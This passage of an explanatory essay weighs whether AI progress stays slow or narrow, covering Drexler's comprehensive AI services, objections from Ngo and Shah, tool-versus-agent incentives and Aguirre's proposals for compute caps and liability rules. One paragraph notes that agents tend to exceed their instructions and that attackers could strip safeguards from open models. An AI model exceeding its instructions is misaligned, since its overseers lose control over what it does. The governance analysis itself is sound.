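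*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (Hao He and colleagues, 2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but the increase faded within a few months. Their code also became more complex and triggered more warnings from automated quality checks, and these problems lasted. The study found that the added complexity slowed later work. It covers earlier tools, so newer agents may do better.

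Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before (2.8/1.3 ≈ 2.2). Testing, design and decisions about what to build probably held back releases, and users have limited time for new software.

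These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that faster work on one task produces a much smaller gain for the whole organisation. They are weaker evidence that the delay will last for decades, because most of the data cover a year or two and companies had hardly begun to reorganise around agents that can work for hours.

### If capabilities froze at the level of late 2026

If the best systems never improved on those of December 2026, but companies kept finding uses for them and running costs kept falling, for years AI would still seem to most people to be advancing. In Plateau, the Centre for Future Generations expects smaller models to run offline on phones, and a model that required a data centre in 2026 might eventually do the same.

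Doctors could use AI for a second opinion and learn from experience which of its suggestions to check. Languages with few speakers and specialised trades would get their own models. Many young people might come to rely on AI companions for friendship and therapy, which the Government Office for Science fears would weaken their resilience and motivation to form real relationships. Fake video and automated persuasion would get cheaper, which could make elections harder to trust even without more persuasive models.

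The clearest changes at work would come in programming and other jobs whose results can be checked. An office worker might supervise several AI agents and spend more time deciding what to ask for and checking the answers. People would still do most long professional assignments, which the best models of 2026 usually failed.

Junior staff would have the most to lose, because they do many of the short, well-defined tasks that AI can already handle. If employers stopped hiring them, some professions would eventually run short of experienced people to check the AI's work. If AI stopped improving, universities and employers could at least redesign training around its known strengths and weaknesses, which would no longer be changing.

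The economic gains might be modest. The Government Office for Science compares the long-term result of the Slow Burn scenario, if barriers to adoption persist, to the spread of information technology in the 1990s. A freeze in AI progress could reduce one risk of investing, since a company would no longer have to worry that next year's model would make its new system obsolete.

Risks would keep changing, because dangerous abilities would spread to more people. Developers of open-weight models would probably catch up with the leading models, which would have stopped improving. Anyone with enough hardware could then use abilities that only a few companies controlled in 2026, such as finding hundreds of flaws in an operating system, and attackers could remove the models' safeguards.

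Defenders would have the same tools as attackers and could repair old software before attackers exploited it. Large companies would probably do this quickly, but small firms, hospitals and local governments often run software that nobody has updated for years, so the first few years after a freeze could be more dangerous than later ones.

As agents became familiar, companies would also give them more access to money, records and machinery. An agent with the same tendency to exceed its instructions could then do more damage than it could in 2026. But safety researchers could study the same models for years instead of starting again with new ones every few months.

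A freeze in AI progress might not last, and the Government Office for Science warns that slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. Chips and data centres would have kept improving in the meantime, so a better method discovered after ten slow years could run on far more computing power than existed in 2026.

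## Whether many narrow systems could do the work of a general one

If AI stopped improving at the level of late 2026, people would still have broad models. In another slow future, nobody builds a general system, and companies produce specialised ones until almost every job has one. Together, those systems might do everything a general one could. Whether that would be an alternative to AGI or a way of reaching it depends partly on what makes a system narrow.

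### Four senses of "narrow"

People use the word "narrow" for at least four different limits:

- Narrow training means that the system learned from data or practice in one field.
- Narrow tasks means that it is competent only at a limited set of jobs.
- Narrow goals means that it works only toward the result of its current task, within fixed limits on time and resources.
- Inability to learn means that it cannot pick up a new kind of task unless developers retrain or rebuild it.

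The usual contrast with AGI combines narrow tasks with inability to learn. The other two limits often accompany them, but not always.

| System | Training | Tasks | Goals | Learns new kinds of task on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Chess positions | Playing and analysing chess | The current game | No |
| AlphaFold | Known protein sequences and structures | Predicting molecular structures | The current prediction | No |
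| Self-driving car | Real and simulated driving | Driving in suitable places and weather | The current trip | No |
| Large language model | Text, code and often images from most fields | Very many | Usually the current request, though an agent can work for days | Partly, within a conversation |
| Router with specialists | Whatever the specialists learned from | Everything the specialists do | Usually the current request | No, unless a specialist can build others |

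The method used to build a narrow system, such as a chess engine, may itself be more general. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with the same learning procedure, but each network it trained could play only one of them.

Whether a task is narrow also depends on how finely one divides it. Driving can be counted as one task or as several, since a self-driving car has to recognise objects, predict what other drivers will do and plan a route through traffic.

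The router is the hardest case. It is a program that sends each request to the most suitable specialist, so its own task is very narrow, yet a user who sees only the router has access to everything the specialists can do. One way to build it is to represent every request and every specialist as a list of numbers, or vector, and compare them:

similarity = (q · k) / (|q| × |k|)

Here q is the vector for the request and k is the vector for a specialist. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means the two have little in common. For example, with two numbers in each vector, a request at (3, 4) scores 0.96 against a specialist at (4, 3) and 0 against one at (4, −3). Real systems use tens to thousands of numbers. If even the best score is low, probably no specialist covers the request.

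### Comprehensive AI services

The most detailed case for replacing a general system with many specialised ones is *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls his model comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

A service is a task that an AI system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Services typically "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler's favourite example is translation, where a system takes in one text, produces another and stops. Extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology might improve its translations, but would not give it a reason to do anything except translate.

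So a service can have very broad training. Its tasks can also be fairly broad, since Drexler expects some services to coordinate others. He cares most about limiting a service's goals.

He also separates learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories could still solve those problems. Similarly, a company can train a translation program, then distribute millions of identical copies that learn nothing more. No individual service needs to learn a new job, as long as another service can build a system for it.

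Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new kind of scan. In Drexler's model, separate services would turn the request into a specification, ask the hospital about anything unclear, propose designs, train candidate systems and try to make them fail. Others would monitor the finished product and use its mistakes to improve the next version. The scan reader would contain none of these services. The developers could also pool experience from every hospital that used it, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day.

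A collection of narrow systems becomes general because it can keep adding services. In his slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he explained that the "comprehensive" in CAIS corresponds to the "general" in AGI. He avoided the term AGI because people usually use it to mean a single agent.

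### How research itself becomes automated

Research on AI is also made up of tasks, so Drexler applies the same reasoning to it:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate all human tasks, a few at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate all of AI research, a few tasks at a time.

The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes most of what a sceptic would dispute. Drexler treats that premise as a hypothesis. His evidence was that researchers in 2017 were already using software to search for better network designs and training rules. People still had to decide what the software should search through, and he expected research to depend on human insight for some time. But partial automation would speed up the rest of the work, including further automation.

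In most accounts of runaway AI progress, a system rewrites itself. In Drexler's version, one set of tools builds a better set, which developers test and then use to build the next. Progress could be just as fast this way, without any system modifying itself.

By 2026 AI was doing a large part of AI research, as he had predicted, but general-purpose models such as Claude did this work, which had not first been divided among specialised programs.

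### Why no unified agent would be needed

Drexler's case against needing a unified agent has five premises:

1. People value AI for the tasks it performs.
2. No task requires every ability, so no single system has to have them all.
3. Developing a new service is a set of tasks.
4. AI can eventually do any human task, including those.
5. Coordinated services can do all this at least as well as one agent with the same abilities.

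If all five are true, a unified agent has no practical advantage over services.

The fourth premise, that AI will succeed at everything people do, makes CAIS a poor fit for a slow future. Drexler thought that progress toward this could be surprisingly rapid. His model therefore doesn't support the view that AGI will arrive late or never, because it describes the form that general AI will take and gives no reason to expect a delay.

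The fifth premise is the most disputed. Drexler argues that a single agent would need the same abilities as the services, plus some way of coordinating them, so putting them all inside one system only hides the complexity. He also thinks most knowledge divides naturally into specialties. A chemical company employs organic chemists, mechanical engineers and accountants, who learn their jobs separately because each needs to know little about the others' work. Its managers need only a small part of what the specialists know.

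He still thinks people will probably build a unified agent unless someone actively prevents it, because so many of them want to.

### Objections and replies

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, accepts that specialised services may replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly all of them. But he doubts that services could match a unified agent after that.

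His most concrete objection is that many tasks do not divide into parts. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went and draw on unrelated background knowledge. He could not see how to split this work between a service that understands ideas and another that writes essays.

Drexler's best reply is that a task that looks indivisible can still have parts. He cites a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few "experts", small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. All the experts started with the same design and specialised during training without anyone assigning them roles.

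This example supports Ngo at least as much. He agrees that a general system might have parts, but he objects to requiring that people define, or at least understand, each part's job, because he expects systems that learn their own internal divisions to work better. The experts in the translation system learned their divisions together inside one network, and they specialised in odd mixtures of grammar and meaning that no human designer would have assigned to them.

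Ngo also points out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If hundreds of services need to understand language and reason about causes, it may be more efficient to build those abilities once. A system that had them and could learn new tasks as quickly as a person would no longer be a narrow service. Drexler could answer that many services can share one component, such as a program that interprets language. But the large language model, the component developers built for this purpose, can do many of the jobs itself.

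Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, bases a similar objection on the history of machine learning. In computer vision and language processing, researchers first connected separate hand-designed stages, then got better results by training one network to do the whole job. Shah therefore expects narrow services to come first, but a unified system to overtake them on any given task once developers have enough data and computing power. The hardest tasks at any moment would still need a structured collection of services, and unified systems would gradually take over those tasks too.

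Drexler replied that nobody can train a system "end to end" on everything, because different jobs connect different inputs to different results. Celestial mechanics and ancient Greek have few useful links, so training one system on both should bring little benefit. Shah conceded that a structured collection of systems would probably work better in situations unlike its training data, but he suspected that the neat boundaries between fields reflect the limits of human minds more than the nature of the work.

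Developments since 2019 mostly support Shah and Ngo. Single language models have replaced many separate programs for translating, summarising and classifying text, and training a model in one field often helps it in another. But some specialised systems remain in use. AlphaFold's successors still predict protein structures, and language models use search engines and calculators for work that those tools do better. Drexler wrote in 2023 that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he had not anticipated. His claim is reasonable if a service is anything that performs a bounded task on request, since a chatbot does that. But defending it this way means giving up the idea that the services would be narrow in what they can do.

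The last major objection concerns the system that would direct the specialised services. Ngo argues that combining such services to do something new requires a broad understanding of the world, so the overseer would have to be much less narrow than the services it directs. He expects Drexler to answer that the overseer could also be made up of smaller services. But something would then have to coordinate those, which raises the same question.

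### A laboratory run by 200 narrow services

Medical research is a good test case because Drexler uses it as an example. He thinks diverse AI systems could do its full range of technical and managerial work, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating all of that work as a single task for one generic system.

Imagine a drug-discovery laboratory with 200 narrow services and no general system. Each service does one kind of work, such as searching the genetics literature, predicting a protein's shape, planning how to make a molecule or reading microscope slides. Robots do the physical work. The project below is invented.

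| Step | What happens | What the services cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The laboratory takes on pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs, instead of a milder but more common disease | A goal |
| Finding a target | A genetics service links an enzyme to scarring, and another service predicts the enzyme's shape | Nothing, because a standard file carries the result from genetics to chemistry |
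| Designing a drug | Services generate 10,000 molecules, reject the ones that look toxic and select 50 to make | A goal: how much risk a possible benefit justifies |
| Testing on cells | One molecule blocks the enzyme and reduces signs of scarring | Nothing |
| Testing on mice | Scarring falls by half, but almost none of the drug reaches the lungs | Notice of an unforeseen problem |
| Explaining the result | The drug worked only in mice that shared cages | Knowledge carried between animal care, microbiology and immunology |
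| Checking the explanation | The laboratory has no service that can analyse gut bacteria | A goal: what the new service should measure |
| Deciding what comes next | A substance made by the bacteria turns out to reduce scarring | A goal: whether to drop the original drug |

The project becomes difficult at the mouse test. One service correctly records that scarring fell, and another correctly records that the drug missed its target, but none of the 200 is designed to work out how both results can be true. The explanation depends on the fact that mice eat one another's droppings. Cage-mates therefore share gut bacteria, which can affect the immune system elsewhere in the body. The animal-care service had the cage records, but no one had any reason to send them to the services that study lungs.

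Two of the gaps are not really evidence against narrow systems, because however capable an AI was, someone would still have to decide which patients to help first and whether to abandon a drug that people had invested in. Drexler expects people to keep such decisions, and laws on medical research often require them to. But setting smaller goals, such as deciding what a new test should measure, is ordinary work for a scientist, so an AI system that could not do it would fall short of AGI.

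Another service could help notice the problem, perhaps by comparing every result with a prediction and flagging the surprises. But if it made 10,000 comparisons with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and someone would have to work out which surprises mattered.

Finding the explanation is harder. With 200 services there are 19,900 possible pairs and about 1.3 million possible groups of three, too many for anyone to plan an exchange of information for each. Drexler's reply to Shah applies here too, since few fields regularly produce information useful to one another, and the laboratory can connect those that do. That works for the genetics and cell-testing steps but not for the mouse result, which is surprising because it depends on a connection that nobody expected.

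Automated service development would not be enough either. If asked, the laboratory's development services could probably use public data to build a program for analysing gut bacteria, but someone would first have to suspect that the bacteria were involved. A router can detect that a request falls in a gap between its specialists, but someone has to turn two conflicting measurements into a question before there is a request to route.

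The missing piece is something like a research director. It would read all the records, know enough about every field to notice when two results conflict, suggest causes and order new services to test them. Developers could call this one more service, but it would have to deal with problems nobody had described in advance, and the laboratory could learn new kinds of work through the services it ordered. If the same director did equally well in engineering and law, it and its services would together be a general system.

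A large language model might serve as the director. It would have been trained on texts from all three fields, and scientists have already published a good deal on how gut bacteria affect drugs, so it might well produce the right explanation. But it might also produce wrong ones, so scientists would have to check its work closely. The laboratory would also no longer consist only of narrow services.

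If human scientists filled the gaps instead, the laboratory could still be far more productive than today's. Suppose a project takes five years to reach the mouse result and its explanation, with four years of routine work and one year of human judgement. If the services cut the routine work to four months, the whole project would take 16 months, almost four times as fast. Further improvements to the services could save at most another four months, because the human judgement would still take a year.

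### Weak and strong readings

The claim that narrow systems will do the work of a general one can mean two things. On the weak reading, no single system is general, but the collection can do or learn nearly any task. On the strong reading, there are some human tasks that no combination of systems can do.

The two readings differ on whether the collection of narrow systems can take on unfamiliar work without people filling the gaps. In the laboratory example, the weak reading is true if software explains the mouse result and can do the same in other fields, and the strong reading is true if scientists must always step in.

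A collection of services could do nearly every step of most jobs and still leave most jobs unfinished, so it isn't enough to count the steps it can do. Suppose a typical project has 40 steps, the services can do 95% of all steps, and the gaps fall at random. Only about 13% of projects would run from start to finish without a person (0.95^40). At 99% coverage, the figure would be 67%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real gaps would cluster in the harder projects.

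The weak reading probably describes AGI, because the definition of AGI doesn't require a single program. A client who could give the collection any new job and get it done would have little reason to care how many programs were involved. The effects on employment and research could also be much the same. Drexler accepts this, since he considers "comprehensive" effectively equivalent to "general" and includes a seamless interface among the services. Ngo similarly argues that if any part that does useful work counts as a service, each lobe of the human brain is one, yet the whole brain is still a general intelligence.

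Services owned by hundreds of companies can plausibly be called a system if software coordinates them. Telephone networks also have many owners, and callers can still reach almost anyone. But there is a good objection to calling the services a system if people have to find them, connect them and deal with their failures, because the collection is then general only with human help.

The way developers organise general AI could matter a great deal for safety. If they built it from separate services, they could test each one, inspect what passes between them and have one check another's work. The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that the services would stay separate, because someone could connect one that makes plans to one that carries them out and give the pair access to all the rest. Shah thought Drexler would not count this as a unified agent, since nobody would have trained the whole to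 pursue one lasting goal. The two sides disagreed about the collection's goals and how easily people could control it, but neither doubted that its abilities could be general.

The strong reading is therefore the only real alternative to AGI, and it is harder to satisfy than it sounds. The uncovered tasks must make up a substantial part of human work, because a collection of systems that failed at only a few tasks would still meet the definition. AI must also be unable to do them. Judging cases would not count if the law required human judges but AI could decide cases just as well, because the ability would exist even if courts chose not to use it.

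Whether many narrow systems could do the work of a general one can also depend on how quickly they learn. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over about half a century. If every new service needed a collection like that, the services might eventually cover any task for which people had gathered enough data, but they would not learn new work the way a competent person does. They would cover fields with plentiful records well but do poorly where each case is unusual, as in much of the work that follows a surprising experiment.

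The strong reading fits late 2026 better than the weak one. All the available AI systems together, including the broad models, still could not complete most long professional assignments without help. Whether that continues depends on whether the alleged limits of present methods are real and on how much companies gain by building more general systems. But nobody has identified a large class of cognitive work that specialised systems could never do, so the strong reading is better supported as a description of the present than as a forecast.

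## Whether a world of narrow systems would stay that way

Narrow systems could do almost all the work people want from AI without stopping anyone from building a general one. How long a world of narrow systems lasts therefore depends on the most determined developer rather than the typical one. Suppose ten organisations can build a general system, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that none does so within 20 years is only about 2% (0.98^200).

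A narrow world can last only if, for every capable developer, general systems are at least one of the following:

- Infeasible, because nobody knows how to build one or can get enough computing power.
- Unprofitable, because specialised systems do the same work for less.
- Forbidden, by governments that can enforce the ban.
- Unwanted, because the people who could build one prefer not to. Armies, for example, have never cloned soldiers, although they probably could.

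Several of the largest AI companies have made AGI their goal. If general systems are infeasible, they will stay so only until someone finds a way to build them. In the Plateau scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, AI agents stay specialised because each field needs its own software to grade their work, and skills don't carry over between fields. In one of the scenario's two endings, a single successful training run changes this, and rival companies soon learn the method by hiring the researchers who developed it. In the other, the same run brings only modest gains and agents stay limited.

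### Why tools tend to become agents

A tool AI gives people information or advice and leaves the action to them, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. An agent AI takes the action itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and better at learning.

Systems that act on their own are more useful than those that only advise because people want results. A driver wants directions only in order to arrive. Waiting for human approval also limits how much a faster program can help. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program would only double its speed. Human judgement may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human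 mistakes increasingly decided games.

Agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 100 degrees. If it tested random temperatures, it would need roughly 100 tests to locate the point to within a degree. If it could choose each temperature, it could halve the remaining range every time and finish in seven tests. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human moves, then became far stronger by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained.

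Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when it shouldn't act. It also leaves out the harm that mistakes can cause, which is why a bank might reasonably prefer a program that cannot send payments to one that has learned not to send them.

The commercial part of the argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?* (If Anyone Builds It) points out that developers build agents because customers want them. The claim about learning was easier to doubt in 2023, when language models got most of their ability from learning to predict fixed collections of text. Since then, reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains.

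An agent can still be narrow. Self-driving cars and trading programs act on their own, but neither can draft a contract. The argument counts against a lasting narrow world mainly because an agent that looks for new data, picks its own tools and adjusts its own training can also learn new kinds of task. Commercial pressure for that ability is weaker than for agents in general, since a bank that wants faster trades doesn't need a program that can learn chemistry.

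Gwern calls reliance on tools a "highly unstable equilibrium", but he accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing at once, could slow or stop the spread of agents.

### The bitter lesson

Another argument that narrow systems won't last comes from the history of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that make use of computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge "by a large margin". He thinks this keeps surprising researchers because they plan as if their computing power were fixed. If it were, adding expert knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But if a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the same budget buys 3.4 times as much after three years and 58 times as much after ten. Sutton concludes that developers should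 build in only the methods for making discoveries, not what people have already discovered.

A general method can produce narrow systems, as AlphaZero's did. Sutton's lesson therefore counts against the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules people wrote by hand, but much less against AlphaFold, which learned from data. The lesson also depends on computing power getting cheaper, so expert knowledge would stay valuable for longer if that trend slowed. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks how many problems are similar enough to search and learning for the lesson to apply.

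General models have nevertheless overtaken several systems that developers had built or adapted for one field.

| Test | Specialised system | General model |
|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing questions | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4: 90.2% |
| Questions about company accounts | BloombergGPT: 43% | GPT-4: 76% |
| 2024 programming olympiad | o1-ioi: 213 points | o3: 396 points |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 (2024) | Gemini Deep Think: 35 of 42 (2025) |

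The medical result comes from *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023), by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft. They gave GPT-4 no extra medical training. Their software showed it similar questions with worked answers, prompted it to reason step by step and combined several attempts. The finance comparison comes from *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), by Xianzhi Li and colleagues. About half of BloombergGPT's training text was financial.

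The programming case fits Sutton's argument best. OpenAI's researchers hand-designed a strategy that o1-ioi used to generate, sort and submit its solutions. The later o3 had no hand-designed strategy, but it learned during training to check its programs against simpler versions. OpenAI describes both systems in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025).

None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. The general models were newer and probably used more training compute, and the two mathematics scores are from different years. But generality partly explains the difference in resources, because a company that sells one model to every industry can spend more on training than a company that sells only to banks.

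Specialised systems still led where the data look least like text. In CASP16, a blind test of protein structure prediction held in 2024, the leading entries relied heavily on versions of AlphaFold. In weather forecasting, DeepMind's GenCast was more accurate than the leading physics-based system on 97% of 1,320 measures and could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on one chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. The centre reported that the AI model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy.

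Narrow systems such as AlphaFold and GenCast could permanently remain the best at their tasks without preventing the development of general AI. A general agent could run them just as a scientist does, and would have no reason to replace tools that work so well.

### One general model or many specialised ones

A general model is expensive to develop, but one model can serve many fields. Let G be the cost of developing it and S the cost of developing each specialised system. If there are n fields with v tasks each, and the general model costs d more to run per task, the general model is cheaper overall when

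G + n × v × d < n × S

Suppose G is $1 billion, S is $20 million and d is $1. With 10 million tasks per field, the extra running cost is $10 million per field, so the general model saves money once it serves more than 100 fields. With 20 million tasks per field, the extra running cost equals S, so the general model would not be cheaper no matter how many fields it served.

Specialised systems have the advantage in common, repetitive work, while general systems have it in the very large number of jobs that are each too rare to justify a specialised system. Cheap specialised systems could do most of the work and still leave enough of those rare jobs to pay for a general model.

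Small models could save a lot of money. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They think small models could handle 40–70% of the requests that three open-source agent programs send to large ones. Small models can also be better at a particular job. In *LoRA Land* (2024), Justin Zhao and colleagues at Predibase, which sold tools for giving models extra training, tested small models trained this way on 31 tasks. The small models beat GPT-4 by an average of 10 points, and 25 of them could share a single chip.

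Companies had not rushed to use specialised models by 2025. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures found that business customers usually moved to the newest general model instead of saving money by keeping an older one. Within a month of its release, Claude Sonnet 4 had 45% of Anthropic's users. Openly available models, which are the easiest to specialise, handled 13% of companies' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its survey predates the price changes and new models of 2026, so this is only moderate evidence about what companies prefer now.

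The small models in these studies also began as broad language models that developers then trained further for one task. Some developers make such models by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. A market of these specialized models would still depend on somebody building general models.

### Reliability, checking and liability

Narrow systems are easier to test than general ones. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure. That is feasible for a program that reads one kind of scan. A general assistant that does 1,000 kinds of task would need 30 million attempts if each kind had to meet the same standard separately. Fewer attempts would be enough if success at one task predicted success at another, but the uneven results of the 2026 models suggest that it often doesn't.

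Medical regulation already favors narrow systems. By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had listed more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI. The maker of each device has to state what the device is for and provide evidence for that use, which is much harder for a program that will answer any question.

Self-driving cars are the best example of a specialised system that has become reliable in a difficult setting. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance. The researchers worked for Waymo, and its cars drove only in areas the company had chosen.

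Even in self-driving cars, reliability has been a reason to add general knowledge. A program trained only on routine cases may fail badly in an unusual one, and a driver sometimes has to understand a police officer's gestures or guess why a crowd has gathered. Waymo has tested EMMA, a driving model based on Google's general model Gemini. According to Waymo's 2024 paper, EMMA needed a lot of computing power, could consider only a few images at a time and did not use the laser sensors on Waymo's cars. By the end of 2025, Waymo was describing a Gemini-based model as one part of its driving system.

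Liability also gives companies a reason to sell products with limited uses. A company that has to pay for any harm its system causes can estimate its costs more easily if the system does only one thing. But it could get much of the same protection by building a general model and restricting what customers may do with it. So ordinary liability law gives us more reason to expect narrow products than to expect that nobody will build a general system.

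### Proposals to stay narrow by choice

If cost and reliability are not enough to keep AI systems narrow, keeping them narrow would require deliberate restrictions. The most detailed proposal is *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. He believes companies could not control AGI if they built it soon, and he wants governments to prevent its development until someone can show it would be safe.

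Aguirre's main target is the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems with one or two of these properties, under rules that get stricter with each. He proposes four measures:

- Developers would report any model trained with more than 10^25 operations or running at more than 10^18 operations per second.
- Governments would forbid any AI output that depended on more than 10^27 operations in total, and would cap running speed at 10^20 operations per second.
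- Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for ordinary liability.
- Developers would need a regulator's approval before training a system with all three properties. To release it they would have to guarantee limits on its risk and include an off switch that nobody could remove.

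The liability rule is clever because it both restricts general systems and makes them less profitable. A company could avoid the highest legal risk by making its product narrower or less autonomous.

Aguirre thinks people would lose "surprisingly little" by waiting to build AGI, because scientists with powerful tools could make many of the discoveries that others expect from it. He concedes that some cures would take longer, but thinks waiting is still better because people can build AGI later and might not be able to undo a disaster.

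The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, has explored a similar future called the Tool AI pathway. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduces the pathway as one of its detailed scenarios that run to 2035. Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* dates the project to August 2025. The pathway would limit agency more than breadth, with advanced systems that assist people but do not act autonomously. The Foresight Institute presents it as a plausible future to examine, not a prescription. The writers consulted Aguirre, among other experts.

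The systems in such a world might not be narrow in the usual sense. A passive system that could work out the answer to almost any question would have most of the abilities of AGI, and would differ mainly in needing someone else to carry out its plans.

Many supporters of a narrow world seem to want to delay AGI rather than rule it out permanently. According to the Foresight Institute's announcement, nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, "at least for the near term". A reader who quoted this finding had surveyed users of an online forum about effective altruism, and only one of 39 had voted to ban AI agents. One of the Foresight project's organisers replied that people saw Tool AI mostly as an interim solution that would keep open the option of building AGI once society was better prepared. Neither the experts nor the forum users were a representative sample.

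### How a rule could define generality

Aguirre defines a narrow system as one designed and trained specifically for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A highly general system has a wide range of uses, does tasks nobody trained it for and can learn new ones. He counts GPT-4 and DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as general, but not AlphaFold or self-driving cars.

MuZero is hard to classify because DeepMind used the same learning method for chess, Go, shogi and dozens of video games, but trained a separate network for each. MuZero would count as general if the rule applied to learning methods, but each network would count as narrow if it applied to finished products.

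Regulators could start from a product's stated purpose, as they do with medical devices, then test what else it can do. They might give an accounting program problems in biology and law, first in the form it is sold and then after a little retraining. Almost any accounting program built on a language model would fail this test, because the model could still solve the biology problems. The developer would have to train a new model on restricted data or limit the program's output to something like completed tax forms. The second option is cheaper, but the broad model would remain inside the company, where someone could use it for other purposes.

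The cap on training compute avoids these judgements, but it limits a system's strength more than its breadth. GPT-4, which Aguirre considers highly general, used about a fiftieth of the proposed limit. He estimates that AlphaFold used about 100,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Broad models could therefore be widespread even if a regulator enforced the cap perfectly.

Narrow systems could also amount to AGI when combined. Aguirre would allow people to connect many limited components into a highly general and highly capable system, provided that people could understand and control it. Such a system would resemble comprehensive AI services, and it would count as AGI under the usual definition if it could do or learn nearly all cognitive work. Aguirre wants to prevent general AI that people cannot control, rather than to keep AI narrow.

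Aguirre's definition of autonomy also covers any system that people could easily make autonomous. By 2026, people routinely connected language models to software that let the models act. Many broad models that the Foresight Institute's pathway might treat as tools could therefore count as autonomous under his rules.

### Where enforcement or competition could fail

When Aguirre wrote his essay, the proposed cap was higher than the training compute of any existing model. If training compute followed its usual trend of fourfold growth a year, developers would have gone from GPT-4 to the cap in slightly less than three years, reaching it around the end of 2025. A government that adopted the cap in December 2026 would therefore probably have to make companies withdraw products that customers already relied on, and it could not recall open models that people had already downloaded.

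Better algorithms would also weaken the cap. Aguirre cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general models, after five years developers could use 10^25 operations to train a model that matched one trained today with 10^27. A training run just large enough to require reporting would then produce a model as capable as the strongest one the cap would allow today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and, as chips improved, monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Aguirre acknowledges that the cap might not remain useful for long.

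Large data centres are easier to monitor because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Aguirre suggests designing chips to stop working unless a regulator regularly renews their licences. Regulators could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres away. These methods would work best for new chips in countries that cooperate.

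Getting countries to cooperate is the hardest part. Aguirre proposes that the United States stop the largest training runs first, while it negotiates with China and other countries that make advanced chips or host AI development. An international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites, would then verify the limits. The United States could resume training if others refused to follow, so it would not have to hold back alone, but a refusal by one major country could end the arrangement.

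The temptation to cheat would grow as more countries complied, because a country that secretly built the only general system would have no competitors. But if leaders believed, as Aguirre does, that they would lose control of such a system, they would gain nothing by building it first, and a treaty could rest on self-interest. If they thought they could control it, each would have a strong reason to suspect the others. Aguirre admits that efforts to stop major powers from developing technologies they strongly want have a poor record, so he places more hope in persuading them not to want this one.

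## How probable slow progress is and what would reveal it

How long governments have to agree on limits like Aguirre's depends on how soon anyone could build AGI. Published median forecasts range from 2028 to 2116. Much of that spread comes from differences in the forecasting questions, which describe different events and make different assumptions.

### Turning a forecast into a probability

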